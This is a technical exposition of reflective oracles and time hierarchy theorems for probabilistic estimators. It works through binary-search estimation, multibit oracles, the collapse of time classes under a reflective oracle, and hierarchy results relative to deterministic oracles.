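### Estimators that may not halt

If A sometimes runs forever, so does B. Let a be the probability that B outputs 1 and b the probability that it outputs 0, so B runs forever with probability 1 − a − b. Then a is the expected output of A if we count every run that doesn't halt as 0, and 1 − b is the expected output if we count every such run as 1.

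Since the oracle may give any answer for thresholds between a and 1 − b, an answer of 1 implies only that the threshold is at most 1 − b, and an answer of 0 implies only that it is at least a. The final interval therefore shares at least one point with the range from a to 1 − b, so the estimate is within 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ of that range. If A fails to halt once in a thousand runs, the range is 0.001 wide and the estimate is still useful. Sampling works much worse for such an estimator because about 18 of 18,400 runs would never finish, and a program cannot in general distinguish these from slow runs.

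If the search continues forever, the interval shrinks to a single point p\*. Under the looser definition that Leike and colleagues use, p\* can vary from one search to the next.

Take a machine that outputs 1 with probability 1/4, outputs 0 with probability 1/4, and otherwise runs forever. Suppose that the oracle tosses a fair coin for every threshold from 0.25 to 0.75. The first answer, at 0.5, is then random. If it is 1, the next threshold is 0.75, where the answer is also random. A second 1 moves the search into [0.75, 1], where all further answers are 0, so p\* is 0.75. A 0 instead leaves the search in [0.5, 0.75], where every further answer is a coin toss, so p\* is uniformly distributed over this interval. The case where the first answer is 0 is symmetric. Overall, p\* is 0.25 with probability 1/4, 0.75 with probability 1/4, and otherwise uniformly distributed between them.

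Leike and colleagues use the average of p\*, written E[p\*], to complete the machine's output probabilities. The completed probability is E[p\*] for output 1 and 1 − E[p\*] for output 0. In the example, E[p\*] is 1/2, so the completion divides the missing probability equally between the two outputs. If the oracle returned 1 at every threshold in the range, p\* would always be 0.75 and all the missing probability would go to output 1.

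The result is a measure, so its probabilities add up to 1. The original probabilities a and b form only a semimeasure, because their sum can be less than 1. The completion never lowers the probability of either output. Since p\* always lies between a and 1 − b, its average does too, so E[p\*] is at least a and 1 − E[p\*] is at least b.

A single search approximates p\*, but the completed probability is an average over many searches. Wyeth and colleagues therefore describe a program C that converts the random limit p\* into a coin toss, just as B does with A's random result. C draws a second random number u between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, while it runs the search on B. It outputs 1 once the digits drawn so far place u below the current interval, and 0 once they place u above it. For a given p\*, the chance that u falls below p\* is p\*, so C outputs 1 with probability E[p\*] overall.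 The chance that C is still running roughly halves with each query, so C halts with probability 1. A binary search on C then finds E[p\*] with the usual guarantee.

None of this is necessary for a step reflective oracle, which has a single cutoff for each machine. The binary search always converges to that cutoff, which is also the completed probability.

Leike and colleagues describe the completion as consistent, meaning that a machine that runs another machine is completed in the same way as the machine it runs. The fixed point in the existence proof has this property because its eval function gives a machine the same value before and after a deterministic step. But the two conditions in the definition don't guarantee it. If L runs forever, so does a program that waits one step and then runs L, and the conditions allow an oracle to complete one of them to 0 and the other to 1. Wyeth and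 colleagues treat the completion as a property of the particular machine, since two machines with identical output probabilities may have different completions.

### From single bits to strings

A program that predicts a sequence needs probabilities for whole strings of bits. Let M be a machine that writes its output from left to right and cannot erase. To find the probability that M's output begins with a given string s, we can build a yes-or-no machine that runs M until it has written as many bits as s has, then outputs 1 if they match s. If M is sure to write that many bits, binary search finds the probability to within 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ after k queries, whatever the length of s.

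The difficulty arises when M may stop writing. Suppose M runs forever without writing anything. Then the machine that checks whether the output begins with 0 never halts, and neither does the machine that checks whether it begins with 1. A single-bit oracle can complete both to 1, so that the probabilities of the two possible first bits sum to 2. The oracle completes each machine separately, but the probabilities of different strings must be consistent with each other.

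*Multibit reflective oracles* solves this by building the requirement into the oracle. A query consists of a machine M, a finite string s and a threshold q, and it compares q with the probability that M's output begins with s. (The post reverses the usual answers, so that 1 means that q is the larger of the two.) The oracle has a second part, which assigns to every machine a probability distribution over infinite sequences of bits. If we write P(s) for the probability that the sequence begins with s, this distribution must satisfy

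P(empty string) = 1 and P(s) = P(s0) + P(s1),

where s0 and s1 are the string s followed by a 0 or a 1. The oracle answers every query about M according to this distribution. P(s) must also be at least the actual probability that M writes s, so the oracle only fills in what M leaves out.

The step rules for eval now need a rule for writing a bit. If M writes the bit 1 and becomes the machine N, then M's probability for a string that begins with 1 is N's probability for the rest of that string, and M's probability for any string that begins with 0 is zero. For a machine that writes a 1 and then runs forever, this gives P(1) = 1 and P(0) = 0. The values of P(10) and P(11) add to 1 but are otherwise arbitrary. These step rules are part of the definition, so a multibit oracle must give a program the same completion with or without a one-step delay.

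The existence proof applies the same Kakutani argument to a smaller set of candidate oracles. Any weighted average or limit of distributions that satisfy the equations for P also satisfies them, so this set is still convex and compact.

With this oracle, a program can estimate the probabilities of a Solomonoff-style predictor. Let U be a machine that draws a random program and runs it, where a program's probability of being drawn halves with each extra bit of source code. Two binary searches give P(s) and P(s1), the probabilities that U's output begins with s and with s1, and the ratio P(s1)/P(s) is the probability that a 1 follows s. If a program M′ has probability C of being drawn, U's probability for any string is at least C times that of M′. The predictor therefore never rules out a sequence that some program can produce, even though many of the programs it draws stop producing output.

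Multibit oracles are convenient, but they add no power. *Multibit reflective oracles* mentions a way to build one from a single-bit oracle using three separate tricks. *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* describes a simpler approach, which represents a sequence by a machine that takes the bits so far as input and outputs only the next one. A single-bit oracle can then estimate the probability of each bit given the earlier ones, and the probability of a string is the product of these conditional probabilities. The products satisfy the equations for P because the completed probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1 at each position.

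This approach takes more queries. The error of a product of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most the sum of the errors of its factors, so for a string of 100 bits and a total error of 0.01, each factor needs an accuracy of 0.0001. That takes 13 queries per bit, or 1,300 in all, compared with six for a multibit oracle. But if the 100 bits are fair coin tosses, the string has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the six queries show only that it is at most 1/64. The 1,300 single-bit queries determine the probability to within about 1.2% of its actual value. The multibit search needs 106 queries for the same accuracy.

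To predict from a mixture of such next-bit machines, a program can use rejection sampling. It draws a machine at random and generates as many bits from it as there are in the observed sequence. If the bits match the sequence, it outputs the machine's next bit; otherwise it starts again with a new draw. If the observed sequence looks like 100 coin tosses, this can take on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, but another program can still estimate the result with a few queries. A commenter on the post points out that the method requires weights that a program can compute to any chosen accuracy. A program can only approximate the weights that Solomonoff induction normally uses from below, without knowing how close the approximation is. The commenter says the construction by Leike and colleagues can handle these weights if it is formalized properly.

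Wyeth and colleagues extend the method to outputs with more than two possible symbols, such as the moves in a game. Their oracle takes the symbol as part of the query and has a cutoff for each symbol. With two symbols, one cutoff determines the other, but with three or more, completing them separately could again give the wrong total. Their definition therefore requires each machine's cutoffs to add up to 1. A program can then find them with a binary search for each symbol except the last, whose probability is whatever remains.

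## The collapse of time classes for estimators

The time the binary search takes depends on the length of an estimator's code, but not on how long the estimator runs. *Time hierarchy theorems for distributional estimation problems* therefore concludes that, with the oracle of Fallenstein and colleagues, fast estimators can solve exactly the same estimation problems as estimators that run for any length of time. The post appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in 2016, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed it as new in its May newsletter (MIRI 2016).

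In the post's sketch of the argument, a fast estimator finds the slow one's expected output by binary search and is therefore "not a worse predictor". To turn this into a proof, we need to check that a small error in the expected output changes the score only slightly.

### A fast match for every estimator

Let A be any estimator that halts with probability 1 on every input. A may consult the oracle, and its running time may be exponential or worse. The fast estimator F contains A's code. On an input x of length n, F searches for μ(x) = E[A(x)] until the error is at most 1/n, which takes log₂ n − 1 queries, rounded up. F runs in time proportional to n, or to n log n if it has to write out each query from scratch.

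The first step of the proof compares A with an imaginary estimator that always returns μ(x). For a fixed pair (x, y),

E[(A(x) − y)²] = (μ(x) − y)² + Var A(x),

because A's coin tosses and the oracle's answers to A are independent of y once x is given. The variance is never negative, so the imaginary estimator scores at least as well as A.

The second step compares the imaginary estimator with F. Write F(x) = μ(x) + d, where d lies between −e and e. Then

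(F(x) − y)² = (μ(x) − y)² + 2d(μ(x) − y) + d² ≤ (μ(x) − y)² + 2e + e²,

since μ(x) and y both lie in [0,1] and so differ by at most 1. Averaging over the pairs (x, y) and combining the two steps gives

score of F ≤ score of A + 2e + e².

With e = 1/n, F's score exceeds A's by at most 0.0201 at n = 100 and by about 0.002 at n = 1,000. To count as better than F, A would need a lead of some constant ε at every sufficiently large n. A lead of 0.01, for example, is impossible from n = 201 on. So A is not better than F, and there is no problem on which a slow estimator is better than every fast one.

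The proof makes no assumptions about the problem. The same F matches A on every problem, even if its distributions are impossible to sample from or y is uncomputable.

The bound is often pessimistic. If μ(x) is the expected value of y given x, the term 2d(μ(x) − y) averages to zero, and F does at most 1/n² worse than A. This applies to the post's own candidate for a hard problem, in which x is the code of a random program that finishes within some long time limit and y is its expected output. If the programs output 0 or 1 and n = 1,000, nine queries about x keep the error below 1/1,000 and the score below one in a million. An estimator that runs x once and returns the result has an expected squared error of 0.25 if x outputs a fair coin toss. It would have to average 262,144 runs to match the nine queries' guarantee.

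Below linear time, the classes remain distinct. Let x be a string of n fair coin tosses, and let y be 1 if x contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. If an estimator stops before it has read all of x, y is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the estimator scores at least 0.25. The oracle doesn't help, because the estimator can't put digits it hasn't read into a query. A linear-time estimator can count the 1s and score 0.

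### Closure under simulation

The collapse means that the class of fast estimators is closed under simulation: if an estimator B is built from fast estimators and halts with probability 1, then some fast estimator returns, on every input of length n, a number within 1/n of B's expected output. B may run the fast estimators a million times, average their results, pass the output of one to another, or return the opposite of what they return.

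B need not be fast. The fast estimator approximates only the mean of B's results, not their spread, and the mean is all the score requires.

Ordinary time classes have no such guarantee. A program that runs n estimators for n² steps each takes about n³ steps, and in general nobody knows how to get the same result in n² steps.

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains why the obvious way of restricting the oracle to questions about fast programs fails to preserve the hierarchy. Suppose that every query includes a number n, and that the oracle has to be right only about programs that halt in time polynomial in n. Let Z be a very slow program that outputs 0 or 1. The program U(n) simulates Z for n steps and returns Z's output if Z has halted by then. Otherwise, it queries the oracle about whether U(2ⁿ) outputs 1, and returns the answer.

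Writing down 2ⁿ takes only n + 1 binary digits, so each program in this chain is fast relative to its own number. But the numbers grow very quickly. If the first is 10, the second is 1,024 and the third is 2¹⁰²⁴, which is more than 10³⁰⁸. Eventually one of the programs has enough time to run Z to the end, and the result passes back along the chain to U(10). A time limit therefore has to apply to the whole chain of calls, not just to each program.

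### Yes-or-no problems in one query

For yes-or-no problems, the fast program makes no errors. Let M be a randomized machine with bounded error, which accepts each input with probability either above 3/4 or below 1/4. To decide an input x, the program writes the code of a machine that runs M on x and outputs 1 if M accepts and 0 otherwise. It then queries the oracle on whether this machine outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The probability is never exactly 1/2, so the oracle's answer is deterministic and correct.

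The program tosses no coins, makes a single query and runs in time proportional to n, whether M takes n² steps or 2ⁿ. Therefore, relative to a reflective oracle, all the bounded-error time classes from linear time upwards are the same.

The query works without the gap between 1/4 and 3/4. If M accepts x with probability 1/2 + 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the oracle returns 1 with certainty, whereas detecting such a small bias by running M would take on the order of 2²⁰⁰⁰ runs. The oracle's answer is undetermined only when the probability is exactly 1/2.

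A single query also settles the bet about the licence plate. A program that tries every possible divisor is slow but never wrong, so the oracle can report whether it would find 7614829 prime. This makes an estimate such as the 22% that Kosoy and Appel calculated unnecessary.

This is a drawback for a theory of how to reason with limited computing time. *Towards reflection with relative optimal predictor schemes* constructs a family of oracles that make exponential-time estimation problems easier. With one choice of oracle, a fast randomized algorithm can solve these problems directly. The post describes such oracles as "bounded analogues of reflective oracles" and rejects them as too strong, because they leave no logical uncertainty (uncertainty about facts that more computation would settle) in exponential-time problems. With its other, weaker oracles, a fast program can generate random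 questions together with approximate answers, but this doesn't enable it to answer a question it is given.

### Where the diagonal proof breaks down

The diagonal proof assumes a fast, correct program K and constructs a program N that runs K on N's own code and reverses the answer. With a reflective oracle, such a K exists for bounded-error machines and makes one query at the threshold 1/2. N is then the liar machine, which accepts with probability exactly 1/2. Because N does not have bounded error, it solves no yes-or-no problem, and K's answer about it doesn't matter.

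This way out is not available for estimators, because N halts and so has an expected output. Let F be the fast estimator of that expected output, and let N output 1 if F's estimate is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. As with the four-query search, N's expected output is then exactly 1/2, and every estimate F returns is within 1/n of 1/2.

Even with unlimited time, N cannot compute F's average estimate by listing F's possible coin tosses, because F tosses no coins. Its randomness comes from the oracle's answers, and N has no list of the possible answers and their probabilities.

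N could instead run F 1,001 times and output 1 if the average estimate is below 1/2. If N's expected output were above 1/2, the oracle would answer 1 to the first query of every search. All 1,001 estimates would then be above 1/2, so N would always output 0 and its expected output would be 0, a contradiction. An expected output below 1/2 is ruled out in the same way. N must therefore output 1 with probability exactly 1/2. The oracle answers the first query of each search with a fair coin, and N outputs 1 if most of the 1,001 coins land on 0.

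N could also ask the oracle whether F's average estimate is above 1/2 and output the opposite of the answer. As with the liar machine, either fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle must answer at random. It can do so only if F's average estimate is exactly 1/2, which requires N's expected output to be 1/2. The oracle therefore has to toss a fair coin for N's query and another for F's first query.

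More elaborate attempts fail too. However long N runs, it is a program that halts, so the score calculation applies to it.

### What the fast estimator needs

The proof requires A to halt, although rare exceptions add little error. If A runs forever with probability at most 1/n, F's estimate is still within 2/n of A's expected output, whatever value we assign to the missing results. If A often runs forever, the oracle can fill in the missing results arbitrarily, and F's estimate may be far from y.

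F also has to contain A's code. The collapse provides a fast match for each slow estimator, but it does not identify a good estimator for a given problem. If a program can sample from the problem's distributions, A can do the search itself. It can draw 2ⁿ sample pairs, test every program of up to n bits on them for at most 2ⁿ steps per pair, and apply the one with the best score to x. F needs only the code of this search, which is short. F then gets the best-scoring program's estimate with about log₂ n queries, even if nobody knows which program that is.

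F's error is small but generally not zero. Using n queries instead of log₂ n reduces the error to 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, but A's error may still be slightly smaller at every length. A difference this small does not count under the definition of a better estimator.

Each oracle call counts as one step, which hides most of the computation. The deterministic time hierarchy theorem implies that no ordinary program can answer all the oracle's queries within a computable time limit. Suppose that an ordinary program could answer queries of length n within g(n) steps, for some computable function g. Then every decidable yes-or-no problem could be solved in about g(2n) steps by simulating one query. This contradicts the hierarchy theorem, which implies that for any computable time limit, some decidable problems take longer. The collapse therefore gives no reason to expect fast estimators to match slow ones on real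 computers.

### What a hierarchy proof for estimators would need

The collapse restricts how one could prove that more time helps estimators. A time hierarchy theorem for estimators would be false for machines with a reflective oracle, so no argument that is valid for every probabilistic oracle can prove it for ordinary machines. A successful proof has to use some property of ordinary machines that machines with a reflective oracle lack. Simulating other machines and reversing their answers is not enough, because machines with a reflective oracle can do that too.

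The post's author sees "a good chance that existing techniques can't prove it", but allows that the post may overlook a simple argument. If no proof is within reach, the author considers this arguably a more glaring gap than P versus PSPACE, the open question of whether polynomial memory can solve more problems than polynomial time. Hierarchy theorems are practically the only separations that are easy to prove, and the author thinks the proofs are easy for reasons unrelated to why the theorems are true. A diagonal proof constructs a problem that each fast program fails to solve, but it doesn't explain why a long computation should have no shortcut. The construction fails for estimators, although the lack of shortcuts seems just as plausible for them.

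This obstacle is limited, because a proof can work relative to deterministic oracles, the kind complexity theorists normally use to test proofs, and still fail relative to a reflective oracle. For example, enumerating coin tosses shows that exponentially more time gives better estimators. This proof works relative to every deterministic oracle because N can ask the oracle F's questions and get the same answers. The post acknowledges that a collapse relative to a deterministic oracle would be more convincing.

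Complexity theorists have also overcome the same obstacle in a closely related case, by proving time hierarchy theorems for bounded-error machines that receive one bit of advice, which depends only on the length of the input. These theorems are false with a reflective oracle, because a fast program can take the same bit of advice, write it into the query along with x, and decide the problem in one call. The proofs of these theorems must therefore already use some property of ordinary machines that machines with a reflective oracle lack.

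## Whether a deterministic oracle could produce the same collapse

The one-bit-advice theorems rely on a slow program listing every possible run of a fast randomized one. This step fails with a reflective oracle but still works with a deterministic one, so the collapse is harder to produce with a deterministic oracle. *Time hierarchy theorems for distributional estimation problems* leaves open whether any deterministic oracle can produce it. The post proposes a candidate, and its author guesses that such an oracle exists. A theorem published two years before the post rules the candidate out, although a weaker kind of collapse remains possible.

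### An oracle that takes a random string

The candidate moves the randomness from the oracle to the program. A query contains a randomized machine M, a probability p, an accuracy and an extra string z. M may itself consult the oracle. The answer may be wrong for any single z, but the oracle must return 1 for a large majority of the strings z if M accepts with probability clearly above p within some time limit, and for only a small minority if M accepts with probability clearly below p. A fast estimator would run the usual binary search, taking the majority answer at each threshold over enough fresh random strings z to outweigh the wrong answers.

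The candidate oracle can handle the liar machine, which draws a random string z, uses it to query the oracle on whether the machine itself accepts with probability above 1/2, and does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns 1 for exactly half of the strings, the liar machine accepts with probability 1/2, which is consistent with the oracle's rules.

The oracle's guarantee fails for a program that repeats the question with every possible z. Suppose that z has 20 bits, and let N ask this question about itself with all 1,048,576 strings. N outputs 0 if at least half of the answers are 1, and 1 otherwise. Since N uses no randomness, it accepts with probability 0 or 1. If the probability is 0, at least half of the answers were 1, when only a small minority should have been. If the probability is 1, fewer than half of the answers were 1, when a large majority should have been.

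N cannot do this to a reflective oracle. The oracle tosses a new coin for every borderline query, so there is no fixed list of answers to count.

For a string of m bits, N needs 2ᵐ queries. The candidate's guarantee can therefore hold only for programs that run for fewer than about 2ᵐ steps, so the time limit is essential.

### Exponentially more time always helps

With any deterministic oracle, there is a problem on which some estimator with exponentially more time is better than every fast one, even in the post's strict sense of a constant lead at every large length. To construct this problem, list all estimators as K₁, K₂, K₃, …, and stop each after t(n) steps on inputs of length n. At length n, the input is the number i, padded to length n, with probability 2⁻ⁱ. Only finitely many numbers fit, so a blank input takes the small remaining probability. Let y be 1 if Kᵢ's average guess on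 this input is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

Kᵢ's average guess then misses y by at least 1/2 on input i, so Kᵢ's score is at least 2⁻ⁱ/4. For K₁₀ this bound is only 1/4096, but it doesn't shrink as n grows. A slow estimator can compute y exactly by going through all 2^t(n) sequences of coin tosses, so its score is 0.

The same method works for yes-or-no problems. Fortnow and Santhanam, in *Hierarchy Theorems for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, call it a straightforward observation that 2ᵗ randomized steps solve more problems than any number of steps that is negligible next to t. A deterministic program can simulate t randomized steps in about 2ᵗ steps, and the deterministic time hierarchy theorem shows that sufficiently more deterministic time solves more problems. Both parts still hold when programs can query a deterministic oracle, so no such oracle can merge all time classes into one,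 as a reflective oracle does.

A deterministic oracle could at most produce a collapse over a limited range, such as from n² steps to n. The listing argument does not rule this out, because n² steps are too few to go through all 2ⁿ sequences of coin tosses.

### A chain of copies

Without the list, a slow program S can only run the fast program K repeatedly and act on the results. Watson (2014), in *Time Hierarchies for Sampling Distributions*, explains why this cannot guarantee that S differs from K if S runs K on the same input that S was given. However S processes its samples, its probability of outputting 1 is a continuous function of K's probability of outputting 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this function maps some probability to itself, and if K outputs 1 with that probability, so does S.

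Watson avoids this with delayed diagonalization, which Stanislav Žák introduced in 1983. S runs K on an input slightly longer than its own, and lists K's runs only when S's input is long enough to give it time to do so.

Suppose that the only input of each length is the number n itself, and that K runs for n steps and outputs 0 or 1. S uses the lengths from 100 to 2¹⁰⁰ against K:

- At length 2¹⁰⁰, S goes through all of K's possible coin tosses at length 100 and outputs whichever bit K is less likely to output there. Call this bit b.
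- At every shorter length n, S runs K 25,001 times at length n + 1 and outputs the more common result.

The list at the end of the chain takes about 100 · 2¹⁰⁰ steps. This is affordable because the input now has length 2¹⁰⁰.

Suppose that K's probability of outputting 1 is within 0.48 of S's at every length in the chain. At length 2¹⁰⁰, S always outputs b, so K outputs b with probability at least 0.52. At the next length down, S samples K and finds a majority for b with probability above 0.99, so K must output b there with probability above 0.51. That is enough for S to find a majority for b at the following length, and the argument repeats down to length 100, where K must also output b with probability above 0.51. But b is the bit that K is less likely to output at length 100, so its probability there is at most 0.5. K's probability must therefore differ from S's by more than 0.48 at some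 length between 100 and 2¹⁰⁰.

S handles other fast programs the same way at later, separate ranges of lengths. If each program appears in the list infinitely often, S defeats each one at infinitely many lengths.

Watson proves this for any polynomial time limit on K, with a larger polynomial limit for S, and for outputs with any fixed number k of possible values. No fast program comes within 1 − 1/k − ε of S at every length. The distance here is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two programs assign to the same set of outputs. For k above 2, the proof uses an error-correcting code because samples from K may no longer identify b uniquely. The case k = 2 is enough for estimators.

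To turn this into a result about estimators, let y be the output of a fresh run of S at length n. A slow estimator can run S many times and return the average, which is nearly the best possible guess. We can convert a fast estimator into a program that outputs 1 with probability equal to the estimator's expected guess, as in the binary search. At infinitely many lengths, this probability differs from the mean of y by more than 0.48, so the fast estimator's score exceeds the best possible score by more than 0.48², or about 0.23.

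The post's own candidate for a hard problem is hard for the same reason. A program is drawn at random, with short programs more likely, and given the number n. The task is to estimate its expected output within the longer time limit. S has a fixed code, so its probability of being drawn doesn't depend on n. A fast estimator that did well on the whole problem would therefore have to do well on S, which is impossible at infinitely many lengths. The post's author thought existing techniques probably could not prove a hierarchy for estimators, but they can if an advantage at infinitely many lengths is enough to count as one.

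### What this implies for the candidate

Watson notes that the proof relativizes. With a deterministic oracle, S can ask the oracle all of K's questions at the end of the chain, compute b exactly, and pass it down. With a reflective oracle, S cannot compute b because it has no list of the oracle's possible answers. The copying steps still work, but S has no reliable bit to copy. This is consistent with the collapse, in which a fast estimator matches S at every length.

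If K runs for n^1.5 steps, S can carry out the chain within n² steps for large n. At most lengths, S needs 25,001 runs of K plus the simulation overhead, which together take fewer than n² steps. If the chain starts at length m and ends at a length of about 2^(m^1.5), listing K's runs at the final length takes only slightly more than linear time. Therefore, relative to any deterministic oracle, some estimator with n² steps leads every estimator with n^1.5 steps by about 0.23 at infinitely many lengths.

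The candidate guarantees a fast match for every slow program within its time limit, at every length. If the limit allows n² steps and z is short enough to write down in linear time, a fast estimator could match S by querying the oracle with random strings. This contradicts Watson's theorem, so no deterministic oracle can provide this guarantee, and the author's guess is wrong in this form.

### One bit of advice

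The comments under the post approach a hierarchy for estimators differently, using the theorems about bounded-error machines with advice. Boaz Barak proved the first of these in 2002 using an instance checker, a randomized program that tests another program's answer to a hard problem. If the tested program always solves the problem correctly, the checker returns the right answer. Otherwise, the checker may return "I don't know", but it almost never returns a wrong answer.

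Barak takes a problem that is as hard as any in exponential time, runs all programs on it in parallel, and stops when a checker confirms an answer. This search takes at most polynomially longer than the best randomized program for the problem. If the search runs in polynomial time, randomized polynomial time contains all of deterministic exponential time, and the deterministic hierarchy theorem implies that no fixed polynomial time limit is enough. If the search takes longer, Barak pads the inputs until the running time is a suitable polynomial in their length. The program then needs to know roughly how long the search takes, which Barak supplies as about log log n bits of advice.

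Fortnow and Santhanam reduce the advice to a single bit. They allow only certain amounts of padding, so each padded length corresponds to at most one original length, and the bit indicates whether the padding is long enough. Neither their proof nor Barak's relativizes, because the known instance checkers depend on non-relativizing results about interactive proofs.

van Melkebeek and Pervyshev (2005), in *A Generic Time Hierarchy for Semantic Models With One Bit of Advice*, replace the checker with delayed diagonalization and obtain a proof that does relativize. For any rational numbers 1 ≤ c < d, they construct a yes-or-no problem that bounded-error machines with one bit of advice can solve in time nᵈ but not in time nᶜ.

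In this construction, the slow machine M again copies a fast machine K from longer inputs to shorter ones. But K may now receive either bit as advice at each length, and with the wrong bit it may violate the bounded-error condition. M therefore uses two shorter lengths for each longer one, and copies K with advice 0 at one and K with advice 1 at the other. At each of these lengths, M's advice bit indicates whether K has bounded error with the advice bit being copied. If it doesn't, M rejects every input of that length, so M never violates the condition.

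The lengths form a tree whose number of branches doubles at every level. The jumps between levels have to be large, or the tree would run out of lengths. Suppose K runs for n steps and the shortest length is about 1,024. Squaring 1,024 seven times gives 2¹²⁸⁰, which is enough time to list the 2¹⁰²⁴ possible coin sequences. The tree then has 2⁷ = 128 branches at the bottom, which fit easily between 1,024 and its square.

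A comment under the post derives a hierarchy for estimators from such a theorem. Fixing M's advice to 0 at every length gives an ordinary randomized program M₀, and fixing it to 1 gives M₁. Both have an expected output on every input, even where the advice is wrong and the program accepts with probability 1/2.

Suppose fast estimators K₀ and K₁ estimate these expected outputs with expected squared error at most 0.01 on every input. A fast machine with one bit of advice could then solve M's problem by using the bit to choose between K₀ and K₁. With the right bit, M accepts with probability above 3/4 or below 1/4, and the chosen estimator's average guess is within √0.01 = 0.1 of this probability. The average guess is therefore above 0.65 or below 0.35, so a fixed number of runs gives the right answer with high probability. This contradicts the hierarchy theorem with advice, so at least one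 of M₀ and M₁ has no fast estimator this accurate.

For yes-or-no problems, M₀ and M₁ are useless wherever they violate the bounded-error condition. Fortnow and Santhanam point out that if their theorem held for machines that have bounded error even with the wrong advice, a hierarchy without advice would follow immediately.

Combined with van Melkebeek and Pervyshev's proof, the comment's argument also holds relative to every deterministic oracle, and it contradicts the candidate without relying on Watson's theorem. The proof requires a machine in the model that can compute the opposite of K's answer in exponential time whenever K has bounded error. A single query to a reflective oracle can give this opposite answer, but the construction also needs a machine that never violates the bounded-error condition, even when K does. Listing K's runs gives such a machine with a deterministic oracle,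 but not with a reflective one.

### Hard inputs and hard lengths

The argument from advice shows only that each fast estimator fails on some inputs. In an estimation problem, an estimator's score is its average performance over a distribution of inputs. If only one of the 2ⁿ inputs of length n is hard, failing on it barely changes the average under a uniform distribution.

Another commenter suggests drawing the inputs from a Solomonoff distribution, which favours inputs with short descriptions. Given n, "the first input of length n on which K fails" is a short description, so the probability of this input has a lower bound that doesn't depend on n. K's average error therefore stays above some constant at every length where K fails. A computable distribution can do the same by giving probability 2⁻ⁱ to the first input of length n on which the i-th fast estimator fails. The post's author replies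 that the distribution was never the difficult part, since even the worst-case version of the hierarchy seemed hard to prove.

Watson's chain has only one input at each length, so the worst case and the average are the same. For yes-or-no problems with uniformly distributed inputs, *Complexity of Distributions and Average-Case Hardness* (Itsykson, Knop and Sokolov, 2016) cites a theorem by Pervyshev. For any fixed polynomial time limit, there is a problem that some randomized polynomial-time program solves on all but a small fraction of inputs, while any program within the limit gives the wrong answer, with high probability, on nearly half of all inputs. Fortnow and Santhanam also prove an average-case hierarchy without advice, using instance checkers.

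The lengths at which fast estimators fail matter more for the post's question. Watson's theorem, as Itsykson and colleagues state it, guarantees a large distance at infinitely many n. In the chain from 100 to 2¹⁰⁰, K may do worse than S at only one length and match it at all others, so S's estimator need not count as better than K in the post's strict sense.

With exponentially more time, the lead holds at every large length, because the slow estimator can list K's runs at the same length and doesn't need a chain. Between n and n², neither Watson's theorem nor the argument from advice gives such a lead. Watson describes the corresponding question for sampling as open, namely whether fast programs can be made to fail at all but finitely many lengths when there are many inputs of each length.

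This doesn't rule out a weaker collapse. An oracle might help fast estimators only at lengths that are extremely far apart, such as 10, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and so on. If fast estimators matched all n²-time estimators at those lengths, no n²-time estimator could outperform them at every large length, and the hierarchy in the post's sense would fail between n and n². Watson's chain would not contradict this, because it could defeat each fast estimator at the lengths in between. The theorems with advice don't rule out such an oracle either. But the collapse would be much weaker than with a reflective oracle, which lets fast estimators match slow ones at every length.

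### Linear time for yes-or-no problems

For ordinary bounded-error problems without advice, the search for a deterministic oracle predates the post. Fortnow and Sipser (1989), in *Probabilistic Computation and Linear Time*, announced an oracle relative to which randomized linear-time programs could solve every yes-or-no problem that randomized polynomial-time programs can. They withdrew the paper in *Retraction of Probabilistic Computation and Linear Time* (1997). Rettinger and Verbeek (2001), in *Monte-Carlo Polynomial versus Linear Time*, studied the truth-table case of the question, where a program must choose all its oracle queries before seeing any answers.

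Some oracles preserve this hierarchy. Fortnow and Santhanam note that randomized polynomial time equals deterministic polynomial time relative to an oracle whose answers are chosen at random once and then fixed, and that deterministic polynomial time has a hierarchy.

The kind of oracle that Fortnow and Sipser announced would not contradict Watson's theorem. S's majority vote over K's outputs can amount to a coin toss. S then solves no yes-or-no problem, but it still has an expected output to estimate. Yes-or-no problems could therefore collapse into linear time relative to some deterministic oracle while the hierarchy for estimators still held at infinitely many lengths.

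### Answers stored at random addresses

A deterministic oracle can still let programs estimate the results of very long computations quickly. The post about optimal predictors rejected oracles for exponential-time estimation problems as too strong. Those oracles adapt a construction that Heller published in 1984. Like the oracle A, relative to which randomness saves an exponential amount of time, they store the results of long computations at many addresses, so a program can look one up by picking an address at random.

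A simplified version builds the oracle in stages. At stage k, it runs every program F of k bits on every input x of k bits for 2ᵏ steps, using the oracle entries filled in so far. If F returns a number v between 0 and 1, then for each string z of 4k bits, it reserves a group of entries labelled with z, F and x, one for each of the thresholds 0, 1/k, 2/k, ..., 1, and marks those whose thresholds are at most v. A fast program can then find v to within 1/k by drawing z at random and looking up the entries in its group.

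The runs may consult the oracle, so a later stage must not change an entry that an earlier run read as blank. The construction leaves all such entries blank permanently. Stage k has 2ᵏ programs, 2ᵏ inputs and at most 2ᵏ lookups per run, for a total of at most 2³ᵏ lookups. Earlier stages add fewer than 2³ᵏ more. For any particular F and x, these lookups can make at most 2³ᵏ⁺¹ of the 2⁴ᵏ strings z unusable, which is fewer than two in a million at k = 20.

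This gives fast randomized programs access to deterministic computations that take exponential time, but it doesn't cover all slower randomized programs. A program that runs for n² steps can toss n² coins, and finding its expected output by listing its runs takes about 2^(n²) steps. The entries for inputs of length n contain results of only 2ⁿ steps. A program that needs a result taking 2^(n²) steps has to look it up at a stage of about n², where just writing an address takes more than n² steps.

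The hierarchy inside polynomial time must still hold, for a more general reason. Suppose randomized programs could do everything they can do in polynomial time within some fixed limit nᶜ. With this oracle, that would include everything deterministic programs can do in exponential time. But a deterministic program can list all runs of an nᶜ-time program in 2^(nᶜ) steps, up to a factor of nᶜ. Deterministic programs could then solve all their exponential-time problems in roughly that many steps, which contradicts the deterministic hierarchy theorem.

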